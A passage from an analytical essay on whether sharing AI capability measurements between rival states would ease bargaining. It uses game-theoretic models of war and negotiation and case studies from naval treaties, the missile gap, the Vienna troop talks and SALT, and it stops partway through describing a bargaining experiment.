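OscarD compares his argument to that of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They propose that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

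The proposal resembles Debs and Monteiro's transparent case. A has no reason to sprint for a larger lead if it knows that B will notice and stop it. This requires that B can see A's progress and that A knows that B can. An institute that both governments trusted could make B's threat more believable, and could also keep B from attacking a project that was less advanced than B feared.

B would still have to decide what counts as coming close. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI research may speed up gradually, and governments might recognise the decisive moment only afterwards. B will sabotage ordinary commercial work if it sets its threshold low, but if the threshold is high, A may cross it before B's analysts notice.

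Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but the nuclear programme continued. An AI developer that lost a data centre would still have its researchers and methods, and probably copies of its models elsewhere. B might have to attack repeatedly, and A could retaliate each time.

The information that supports deterrence could also help a state to attack first. In Fearon's model, the advantage of striking first can leave no division that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, and whichever state strikes first wins 70 per cent of the time. Each can then expect 60 from striking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them 60. Publishing the locations of data centres could create this kind of advantage if it made them easier to destroy. A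 might respond by hiding or fortifying its data centres, and B would again have to guess.

These are strong objections to relying on sabotage as a lasting arrangement, but weaker ones to B having some ability to interfere, because without that ability A may have little reason to negotiate. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a state from pursuing nuclear weapons is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without the deal.

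### Using the warning to negotiate

Disclosure could give B time to seek a deal before its position collapses. Bas and Coe's study of nuclear deals only partly supports this. They conclude that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal must offer more to the state with the programme, though its rivals can enforce it by threatening immediate conflict. If that state expects a generous offer later, it will refuse an early deal.

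For the same reason, A might read regular reports of its own progress as a guide to how long it should hold out. An early warning is more useful if the two states can also slow the change down. Suppose the future consists of three periods worth 100 each, and that B's chance of prevailing falls to 0.1 in steps instead of all at once:

| Period | B's chance of prevailing | What B could expect from fighting | What A must pay B in this period |
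|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.5 | 190 | 80 |
| Second | 0.4 | 110 | 70 |
| Third | 0.25 | 40 | 40 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

B ends up as weak as before, but its power never falls so fast that A cannot compensate it in time. B collects 190 in total, most of it early, and has no reason to fight. A gets 210, more than the 190 it could expect from a conflict.

A would have to stick to the agreed pace. If B could see A start to accelerate in the first period, B would attack while its chances were still even, so A would lose 20 by accelerating. If B could not see the acceleration, A might go ahead and take the rest. Regular reports on A's progress would therefore help enforce a staged agreement, although a single report predicting a sudden jump might have prevented one. The reports would have to arrive faster than A's AI could improve itself, which may be difficult if the acceleration is as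 sharp as some researchers expect.

States can also bargain over what makes them strong. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that when states have complete information and can negotiate over the sources of their power, shifts in power never lead to war. Chadefaux gives demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes as examples of states limiting their own future strength. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was sometimes willing to let its rivals make gains too.

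In the example where the shift happens all at once, A would have to leave B with at least a one-third chance of prevailing. It might do this by letting B buy enough advanced chips to keep up, or by capping its own computing power. Disclosure would help A and B work out how many chips B needed or how low the cap had to be.

But A might worry that whatever it gave up would make B too strong. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon explains that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power abruptly. A could easily hand over computing power in small amounts, but giving B a copy of its best model could close the gap overnight.

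B may also be unsure whether A would misuse a larger lead. *Hedging for Better Bets* suggests that a declining state can respond with limited containment, short of war. This reduces what a hostile rising state could gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. B might restrict exports of materials that A needs and see whether A still lets inspectors into its laboratories. This could prevent a war between states with compatible goals, but it would do less to reassure B about the government that A might elect in five years.

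OscarD suggests that A might make the missing commitment by building an AI system that would refuse to help A disempower other countries. B would then need evidence of how A had trained the system, as well as how capable it was, and some assurance that A had not kept another system without the restriction.

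## Showing capability without giving it away

The institute could measure A's lead only because both governments agreed to let it into their laboratories. A government deciding whether to do so will think about what else a visitor might learn there.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons because of a *transparency–security trade-off*, in which the access that would reassure one side may also help it beat the other. They point out that a government can usually prove it is not arming by giving its rival enough access, so fear of secret cheating cannot explain the lack of agreements on its own.

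Suppose A and B have an agreement worth 50 to each, and A's inspectors check that B keeps to a cap on computing power. B gets 80 if it cheats unnoticed and 30 if the inspectors catch it, so it will comply only if the chance of being caught is at least 60 per cent. If the two sides race instead, each loses 10 and the winner takes the full 100, so A will comply only if its chance of winning is no more than 60 per cent. If the visits needed to deter B also show A how to disable B's data centres, A's chance might rise to 70 per cent, and it could then get 60 by racing. B can foresee this and keeps the inspectors out. Giving A a larger share would not easily save the deal, because B would then gain less from complying and the inspectors would have to watch it more closely.

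Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival start to cheat and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would not be weakened by signing.

Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq shows why resisting inspections is poor evidence of cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could therefore never reassure the world that the programmes were over, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

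The trade-off gets worse when inspectors have to look in more places, or when other secrets are close to what they inspect. To check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, inspectors need to visit a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they could need to visit many military bases, because the work is small and easy to disguise. A cap on computing power is like the ban on producing material, because large data centres are hard to hide, while a ban on certain kinds of AI research is more like the ban on making bombs. Measuring capability is more intrusive than checking a cap, because someone has to test the best model itself.

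### Why a state may prefer to keep its rival guessing

In Fearon's example, Japan could not prove how good its army was, but other states have proved their strength. In 1887, during difficult negotiations, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) uses this and other cases to argue that leaders have often revealed their capabilities credibly and with little loss to themselves.

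Russia could not cancel Germany's alliance by learning about it, but other advantages disappear once a rival knows of them. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would suffer losses worth 10 if they fought. A thinks B has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so it offers B 40. B has a secret cyberweapon that raises its true chance to 60 per cent, so it can expect 50 from fighting after losses. If B reveals the weapon and A has no defence, they can agree to give B 60. But if A could use the information to cut B's chance to 45 per cent, B would get only 45 by revealing the weapon, so it fights instead. B therefore reveals the weapon only if at least half of its 20-point advantage would survive.

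A high test score is more like Bismarck's treaty, because learning what B's model can do doesn't let A make the model worse. A list of the flaws the model has found in A's computer networks is more like the cyberweapon, because A would repair them once it saw the list. B could safely prove that its model is good at finding such flaws by testing it on someone else's software.

States may also create the uncertainty themselves. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) studies two states that start with no secrets and choose how much to arm before they bargain. It finds that each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain of its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

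A simpler model in Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues' *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (2019) helps to explain why peace is not certain when states can arm in secret. Suppose a conflict over a prize of 100 destroys a fifth of it, and a strong state beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time. A strong state then expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 from fighting a weak one, and two equally strong states expect 40 each. If B were sure that A would stay weak, it could arm in secret, reject an equal split and fight for 64 instead of 50. This would pay if arming cost less than 14. If both states were certain to arm and never fight, either could secretly save the money, because nobody would test its strength. So each state arms some of the time, and neither knows whether the other has armed.

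AI fits this model imperfectly. Companies build capable AI systems to sell them, and would do so even if governments were certain of peace. The model applies better to the difference between what a country's laboratories have released and what they are keeping back.

### What a rival could do with the information

A rival can learn from a test result what is possible, but with the trained model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it can run a copy at once. Algorithms give a rival more than a test result but less than the weights, since it needs its own chips and data to make use of them.

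*Elicitation methods* are ways of getting the best performance out of a model. Evaluators need them because a careless test will understate what a model can do, but a rival that learns a method could also use it to improve its own models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Some developers later built the instruction into their products.

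Government AI safety institutes already have to decide what to share. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) sorts their information by whether it is commercially sensitive and how much harm a leak could do. She would share testing standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default, and decide case by case on detailed testing methods, capability forecasts and test results for released models. She puts results for unreleased models in the most restricted group, along with weights and algorithmic secrets, though an institute might still share them with a close ally.

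Her proposal is for an international network of institutes, so two rivals would presumably be even more cautious. This is a problem for capability transparency because A would need results for unreleased models to find out whether B is secretly strong, and those results are among the hardest to share. Testing standards are easy to share but don't show who is ahead.

The same difficulty arises when Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of cooperation. They ask whether working together would advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge shared protocols and research on verification to be easier than shared infrastructure or joint testing. Joint testing is harder because it is meant to uncover something new, whereas verification can often just confirm a claim a state has already made.

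States can safely share some safety methods. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post, proposes that states share their *alignment* methods, which make an AI system behave as its developers intend, and keep their capabilities secret. This is nearly the reverse of what the institute does. It could make a race less dangerous, but A would still not know what to offer B. The post claims that publishing alignment methods gives away no strategic advantage, then concedes that training models on human feedback improves both alignment and capability. It suggests removing the details that would help a rival build better models, and accepting a small loss where this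 is impossible.

### Four ways to disclose

A and B could disclose their capabilities in at least four ways:

| Design | Who learns what | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark scores | Everyone learns how the submitted models perform | Little beyond targets for others to aim at |
| Confidential exchange | The two governments learn about unreleased models | Unreleased results and perhaps elicitation methods, directly to the rival |
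| Threshold report | Both governments learn whether a system crosses an agreed line | Very little if the evaluator is secure, and a great deal if it is not |
| Full research transparency | Everyone learns the methods as well as the results | Nearly everything except the weights |

Public scores can become common knowledge, but developers choose which models to submit. B could publish scores for its second-best system and hide its best. A would then be as likely as before to make an offer that a strong B would refuse. Scores can also mislead, because a model does better on a test if its training data included some of the questions. Public scores are most useful for correcting a government that has misjudged what its rival has already released.

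Two governments could exchange information about the hidden system in confidence, but neither would have much reason to believe the other's claims about its strength unless its own experts could run the tests. Those experts would have to reveal their best methods for drawing out the model's capabilities or rely on the host's, which might understate what the model can do. Thurnherr adds that companies may stop sharing information with their national institute if it passes on too much. Secrecy would make it easier for leaders to admit that they were behind, but harder to explain to a legislature why they had accepted a smaller share.

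A threshold report can be surprisingly effective. Suppose, as in Slantchev and Tarar's model, that A makes B a final offer on how to divide 100, and that each side loses 10 if there is a conflict, whoever wins. B's chance of winning is 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6, with equal probability, so the least it will accept is 20, 35 or 50. If A knows nothing more, its best offer is 35, and the talks fail one time in three.

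Now suppose an evaluator reports only whether B is in the strongest of the three groups. A offers 50 if it is and 35 if it is not, and B always accepts. A's average result rises from about 53 to 60, and B gets the same result as it would without the report, whatever its strength. A full measurement would prevent the same failures but would also cut the offer to the weakest B from 35 to 20. B therefore has a reason to resist full measurement that does not apply to the threshold report.

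But if the threshold were so high that no state in B's position could cross it, A would learn nothing from the report. And if the evaluator reported every few months on whether B had crossed each of a series of rising thresholds, A would eventually learn B's capability level and rate of progress.

The evaluator would also need enough access to reach a correct judgement. A staff member of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this was hard even with cooperative companies. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question in advance and could not just ask a company to describe its training process. The companies could redact the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by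 asking whether anyone was aware of doors that might be unlocked.

This is one evaluator's experience of a broad risk inquiry, and a narrow capability test might need less background. But an evaluator that sees only what the developer chooses to show could miss a stronger, undisclosed model.

The METR author would prefer *total research transparency*. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, proposed this in 2026 as part of Plan A, a possible arms control agreement between the United States and China. Roughly, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment the researcher can run, but the model weights would stay secure. Governments would not have to guess in advance which facts might matter, and outside scientists could help them notice cheating.

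Total research transparency would also change what A and B were bargaining about. If B can read A's algorithms as soon as A has them, A's lead is less likely to grow beyond B's reach, which eases the commitment problem. But A would have to give up much of its advantage at the start and could not take it back if the agreement collapsed. The two states would then be in a close race, which is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that the plan would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and eliminate a large part of the United States' lead, and describes a more limited system based on outside auditors as more likely.

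A leading state might still agree if it thought an unrestrained race was likely to end in disaster. It would not agree just to make negotiations go more smoothly, because a threshold report could do that while requiring it to give up much less.

### A mediator who keeps something back

If no evaluator has access, A and B can only report their own strength, and each has a reason to exaggerate. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) find that a mediator who hears both reports in private and withholds part of what she learns can sometimes prevent more conflict than open talks.

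In the earlier case, a strong state can expect 64 from fighting a weak one, and equally strong states can expect 40 each. If each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong one can expect 52 from fighting a rival of unknown strength, so it refuses an equal split.

Suppose the two states announce their strength to each other. A strong state that hears its rival is weak will accept no less than 64. Weak states therefore want to pose as strong, and to discourage this, talks must often break down when both sides claim to be strong. Even if the states design the talks as well as possible and tell the truth, talks must break down in about 82 per cent of such cases. The overall risk of conflict is about 21 per cent.

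The mediator can do better by sometimes hiding a weak state's weakness. When one state is strong and the other weak, she proposes 64 for the strong one about 69 per cent of the time and an equal split otherwise. She also proposes an equal split in some cases where both are strong. A strong state offered an equal split therefore cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong. There is a 5-in-12 chance that the rival is weak, so fighting is worth (5/12 × 64) + (7/12 × 40) = 50 on average. This is the same as the equal split, so the strong state may as well accept.

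A weak state now has less to lose by being honest, because it sometimes gets half even against a strong rival. The mediator therefore needs to walk away in only 57 per cent of cases where both states report being strong, and the risk of conflict falls to about 14 per cent. Hörner and colleagues prove that, in their model, an arbitrator with the power to impose terms could do no better.

In practice, a mediator would find it very hard to walk away. When both states are strong, she knows that each would rather take 50 than fight for 40, yet she must abandon the talks more than half the time. If she never did, every weak state would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues concede that if a mediator cannot commit to quitting, mediation may be no more effective than direct talks. They also assume that she is impartial, keeps what she hears confidential and has no money to offer. Their result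 also depends on the states being uncertain about who would win, not only about the costs of fighting.

This result compares a discreet mediator with open talks in which either side can lie, so it doesn't prove that secrecy works better than disclosure, as the second diplomat might claim. If the institute could reliably measure both states' capabilities and publish the results, there would always be terms that both states preferred to fighting. As long as the terms were flexible, the risk of conflict in this example would fall to zero.

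A different drawback of publication is that it would reward strength. Meirowitz and colleagues study states that expect talks and can arm in secret beforehand. Open talks make any given dispute less likely to end in war, which makes arming less risky. When the cost of arming is moderate, states arm so much more that the total risk of war rises. A confidential mediator reduces both arming and war, because the proposals that give weak states little reason to pose as strong also give them less reason to arm.

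In the example, a strong state does better than a weak one by about 10 in open talks and by about 7 with the mediator. If the institute published everyone's true strength, the difference would be at least 14, because a strong state could always demand 64 from a weak one. Reliable disclosure could therefore settle today's dispute peacefully but encourage both states to build more powerful AI before the next one, unless their agreement also limited what they could build. Meirowitz and colleagues leave the effect of inspections on arming to future research.

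### Who measures

A threshold report can protect a weak state from worse terms without revealing anyone's methods. However, the evaluator has to know much more than it reports. If A's spies broke into the evaluator's computers, they could steal the secrets B had refused to show A's inspectors.

Impartiality might not be enough to make an evaluator believable. An evaluator that cared only about peace would be tempted to tell A that B was strong even if it wasn't, because A would then make a generous offer. A might therefore ignore the evaluator. Hörner and colleagues mention earlier research which found that some bias can help a mediator who has her own information to pass on. A would be more likely to believe bad news from an evaluator known to favour A. Two evaluators, one close to each government, might be more convincing than a neutral one if they agreed.

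The states could also do without a referee. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies heavily on the United States and China each checking the other's compliance to its own satisfaction, at first with inspectors who have continuous physical access to AI chips. According to the paper, these inspections could leak sensitive information. Neither state would have to trust an outsider, but both would again face Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

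A and B could also trust equipment instead of people. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals develop verification tools together, so that both have confidence in the results. One of them might hide a flaw that let it fake compliance, but they could publish the designs and pay outsiders to look for flaws. A and B could examine such a device before using it, but they couldn't examine an inspector's loyalties in the same way. Equipment works better for counting chips than for measuring capability, because someone still has to decide which tasks matter and how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance.

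How much risk governments will accept also changes with their politics. Vaynman argues in a book on arms control that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible. States that had expected to be deceived may then risk a deal with intensive verification, while those that already had an informal understanding tend to choose a lightly monitored one.

Partial disclosure therefore answers the objection that a weak state would be punished for its honesty, and much of the objection that a rival would learn how to catch up. A and B would still disagree about who should do the measuring, but they may find this easier to settle if they start small. They could appoint an evaluator to test for one dangerous capability and wait to see whether it kept their secrets before they let it measure anything else.

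## What happened when military rivals learned each other's strength

Outside evaluators have rarely measured a great power's forces, but rivals have often discovered each other's strength by counting ships, photographing missile sites or reading intercepted telegrams. Sometimes only one side learned the truth, and sometimes it became common knowledge.

### The Washington naval talks, 1921-22

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building battleships they could barely afford. Each knew roughly how strong the others were, because battleships took years to build in yards that foreign naval attachés could watch, and annual handbooks listed the world's warships with their tonnage and guns. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, could therefore open the Washington conference by proposing which ships each navy should scrap.

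The Americans also knew, without Japan realising it, that Japan would accept a smaller fleet than it was demanding. Its negotiators were asking for a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one, but Tokyo's instructions let them settle for 60. The Americans learned this from the "Black Chamber", a codebreaking bureau that Herbert Yardley ran for the State Department and the army. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau broke Japan's diplomatic code shortly before the conference and deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months.

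Japan settled for 60 percent of the American tonnage. The final ratio for the largest warships was 5:5:3:1.75:1.75 for the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, according to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Hughes first proposed 500,000 tons for the American fleet. At that size, the ten percentage points Japan gave up equaled 50,000 tons, nearly one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed.

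Hughes learned from the telegrams how little Japan would accept, which is different from how strong it was. In the final-offer example with *w* = 0.3, A cut its offer to a weak B once it knew what B would take, but the talks would have succeeded anyway. The same was probably true in Washington. Telegrams read the previous summer had already suggested that Japan would compromise, and Hughes kept closely to his pre-conference plan. David Hatch, an NSA historian, warns in his introduction to Ferris (2015), *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, that popular myths surround the Black Chamber. More ordinary intelligence work helped too. Munson, in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*, credits the Office of Naval Intelligence with a vital role in collecting information and writing reports for the American negotiators.

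Money and geography explain much of the result. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, and its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, believed his country would lose a shipbuilding race against American industry. Congress did not want to pay for all the ships the US Navy had planned. The United States also promised not to fortify the Philippines or Guam any further, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its home waters. Knowing the size of each fleet made it easier to write the terms, but all three governments already had strong reasons to want a treaty.

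In 1927 the same three governments met in Geneva to limit smaller warships, which they could count just as easily, but they failed to agree. Britain and the United States had not misjudged each other's strength, but Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and heavier ones.

The Washington limits lasted until the end of 1936. Munson notes that the conference has a poor reputation because it failed to prevent the naval race before the Second World War. In 1931 Yardley published a book revealing what his bureau had done, which caused outrage in Japan, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. But nationalists in the Japanese navy had resented the ratio from the start, so it is hard to say whether the revelation made much difference to that decision.

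### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and after Sputnik many Americans believed him. In early 1960 US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have between 140 and 200 intercontinental missiles ready by mid-1961, but Khrushchev knew he had only a handful. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 claiming that the United States was falling behind.

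American spy planes had found no sign of a large deployment, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower was unwilling to publish secret evidence to win the argument. Satellites later photographed areas the planes had missed. The first 12 attempts to use the Corona satellite system failed, but it began to work in August 1960, according to the encyclopedia article *Satellites, Spy*. By September 1961 the American estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, declared that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike.

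Until 1961, only the Soviet leadership knew how weak its nuclear forces were. For part of that year, American officials also knew but had not publicly explained their assessment. Gilpatric's speech made that weakness common knowledge.

No agreement on missiles followed. The Soviet defence minister replied defiantly, and nine days after the speech the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, a quick and cheap way to threaten American cities. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade building long-range missiles. The United States knew it was ahead but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos.

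The speech did not cause all of this. Soviet scientists had been preparing the bomb test for months. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to answer the American missiles in Turkey. He had withdrawn his deadline for a settlement over Berlin four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech did not cause that concession. The two governments agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, but by then the Cuban crisis had frightened them both, and neither agreement limited missiles.

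The Soviet reaction suggests that exposing a state as behind can lead it to gamble. The dynamic race model that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite has the same result when enmity is high. But secrecy had not served Khrushchev well either, because his bluff encouraged the American build-up that left him further behind. If the Americans had learned the truth in 1958, they might have built fewer missiles, leaving him a smaller gap to close by 1962.

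### The Vienna troop talks, 1973-89

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, met in Vienna from 1973 to discuss reducing their forces in central Europe. Using satellites, spies and observers, NATO estimated that the Warsaw Pact had many more soldiers there, and it proposed that each side come down to 700,000 ground troops. The Warsaw Pact gave no figures of its own until 1976, when it reported about 805,000 ground troops. NATO's estimate was roughly 150,000 higher.

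To reach the ceiling, the Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 soldiers by its own figures and about 255,000 by NATO's. The two sides could therefore accept the same ceiling in principle and still disagree about how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had to withdraw. The Warsaw Pact's total was also close to NATO's strength, so accepting that total would have undermined NATO's argument that the East should make larger cuts.

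Soldiers are harder to count than ships. Photographs can show a barracks but not how many soldiers live in it, and the two alliances disagreed about whom to count, because uniformed troops in one army did work that civilians did in another. In late 1985 NATO offered to begin with small withdrawals without agreed figures, if inspectors could check the remaining forces. The talks still ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

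The Vienna talks are probably weaker evidence than they seem that states need agreed numbers before they can make a deal. The failure of the 1985 offer suggests that the disagreement over numbers resulted partly from a lack of interest in a deal. The Soviet Union had little reason to give up an advantage in troops while it still relied on them to control eastern Europe. Several Western governments had entered the talks partly to discourage the US Congress from bringing American soldiers home, and they could achieve that without an agreement.

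The numbers became less of an obstacle soon after Soviet policy changed. Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 without waiting for NATO, and the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures the next month. New talks produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990. It limited tanks, artillery and other large equipment, which inspectors could count more easily than soldiers, and the parties exchanged data when they signed it.

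### SALT

By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union could both photograph missile silos and submarine yards from space. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that these satellites provided more information than ever before and ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence. The Soviet Union had complained about American satellites until it had working ones of its own.

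Soviet secrecy was so strict that the negotiators worked mainly from American figures for Soviet weapons. A Soviet general reportedly took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss such details in front of the Soviet civilians. The two governments had common knowledge of the missile counts, but some of the Soviet diplomats did not know them.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences and agreed to a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. The Americans accepted the smaller number because they had more bombers and warheads. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its forces from them.

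But satellites alone do not explain the timing. In January 1964, more than three years after Corona began to work, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which then had far fewer missiles, rejected the freeze because it would have made its inferiority permanent. It signed a freeze only after it had caught up. Both governments also wanted to spend less on the arms race. The Soviet Union wanted recognition as an equal and feared closer relations between the United States and China.

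The 1972 agreements froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, which a photograph of a silo did not reveal. The arms race shifted to warheads. The United States had begun to fit its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and both countries added thousands of warheads during the following decade.

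### What distinguished the agreements from the failures

The failures in 1927 and 1964 make useful comparisons, because both sides had good counts and still did not agree.

| Talks | Knowledge of the forces under discussion | Balance between the main parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921-22 | Common knowledge | Japan behind and likely to fall further behind | Fixed ratios |
| Geneva, 1927 | Common knowledge | Britain and the United States close | Nothing signed |
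| Johnson's freeze, 1964 | Largely common knowledge | Soviet Union well behind but building fast | Soviet refusal |
| Vienna, 1973-89 | Disputed | Warsaw Pact ahead by a disputed amount | Nothing signed |
| SALT, 1969-72 | Largely common knowledge | Roughly level overall | Freeze on launchers |

The states reached both agreements when the counts of their forces were not in dispute, so reliable information may well be necessary for this kind of treaty, but it was clearly not sufficient. The parties did not have to be equal, since Japan accepted 60 per cent of the British and American capital-ship tonnage in 1922.

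Japan and the Soviet Union both knew they were behind, but they expected different futures. Katō thought an unrestrained race would leave Japan with less than 60 per cent, so a fixed ratio protected it. The Soviet leaders of 1964 thought that racing would bring them level, so a freeze would have kept them behind. If these expectations explain the different responses, B's answer to a proposed cap on AI training will depend less on today's nine-month gap than on whether B expects the gap to close. The institute would then have to report the rate of progress as well as the gap, even though a forecast that A will pull away can also give B a reason to attack.

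Secret knowledge had different effects. Reading Japan's telegrams helped the Americans hold out for better terms but probably did not decide whether there was a treaty. Khrushchev hid his weakness, which let him threaten the West for several years but also led the United States to build up its arms. Only the shared counts gave negotiators numbers they could write into an agreement. A government can use secret knowledge to choose its own demands, but it cannot easily cite that knowledge in a treaty or use it to show a rival that a demand is unreasonable.

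### Statistical evidence

With only a handful of cases, researchers cannot separate the effect of information from the effects of everything else that changed. Statistical studies cover many more pairs of states, but they measure conflict instead of agreement.

Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, combines an analysis of militarised conflict with a bargaining model in which one state makes a final offer. He finds that states know least about what their rivals will accept when they are close to equal in power, and that this uncertainty makes conflict more likely.

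The logistic contest from the race models shows why equality could have this effect. Suppose decisiveness is 5, both states take the same precautions, and A's estimate of B's capability may be off by 0.2 in either direction. If A thinks they are level, B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. If B's chance must be one of those two extremes, and each side would lose 10 per cent of the prize's value by fighting, A will risk a low offer whenever it thinks B is more than 30 per cent likely to be weak. If A is ahead by about 1, the same error leaves B's chance between 0.2 and 1.8 per cent. At either extreme, B would lose more from a conflict than it could expect to win, so A can decide what to offer without knowing B's exact capability.

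If Reed is right, the institute's report would help negotiations most when A and B are close in capability. But the race models predict that this is also when it is most dangerous for the states to learn the truth and then fail to agree. SALT took place at a time of rough equality and good information, and the information seems to have helped. Reed's evidence is less direct than a record of what governments believed, because he infers their uncertainty from the observable balance of power. Equal states might also fight more often simply because each has a real chance of winning.

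The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke studied reconnaissance satellites, which are much closer to an actual change in information. Their data cover militarised disputes between countries from 1950 to 2010 and record which countries had these satellites. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they report that countries that could spy from space were less likely to be attacked in major disputes. The result held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and continuing rivalries. They describe the difference as statistically significant, which means that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but significance doesn't measure how much safer a satellite would make a country.

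Early and Gartzke argue that satellites, unlike most spying methods, work even when the target knows about them. If a government discovers a spy or a hacked computer, it removes the spy or repairs the computer, so the spying state is tempted to use its secret in an attack before the secret loses its value. A state with satellites can openly say it is watching. An attacker then expects to lose the advantage of surprise, and the watching state has less reason to strike first out of fear.

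This supports open observation over secret observation, but most of the countries that owned satellites were rich and many had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to know how much of their safety came from the satellites. Access has since become much wider. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force report that counted 38 countries with reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites in 2018, and companies now sell images as well. Early and Gartzke's limited test of commercial images suggested that these also reduce attacks, though their data cover only about a decade in which such images were widely available.

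Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that visibility can do little to stop a government that has decided to fight. As Russian troops gathered at the border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that losing surprise would make an invasion costly and might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the next month, in February 2022. One war does not refute a statistical tendency, and Gartzke and Early pointed out in a later article that satellite images were helping Ukraine prepare its defences. Even before the invasion, though, they had written that satellites show what an army is doing but not why.

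None of this work measures how often states sign treaties. Two states can avoid conflict for decades without agreeing to limit anything, and an AI race between states that never threatened each other would look peaceful in the data on disputes. Fewer attacks may also make a treaty seem less urgent. The statistical evidence is therefore about whether disclosure prevents wars, and it only indirectly helps answer whether disclosure would help A and B agree on a cap.

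### Experiments on information and commitment

In a laboratory, researchers can change what people know and leave everything else the same. Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, had 70 Harvard students bargain by computer over 10 points, which they could exchange for money. Each game had two stages. In the first, the players were equally strong, and a war would leave each of them with 3 points after a cost of 2. In the second, player A became stronger, so a war would leave A with 5 points and player B with 1 after costs.

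In half the rounds, A's first demand was binding in both stages. In the other half, A could demand more once it was stronger, so B should expect to end up with about 1 point and would do better by fighting at once for 3 points. This is a small version of the commitment problem that arises when the institute reports that A's lead will grow.

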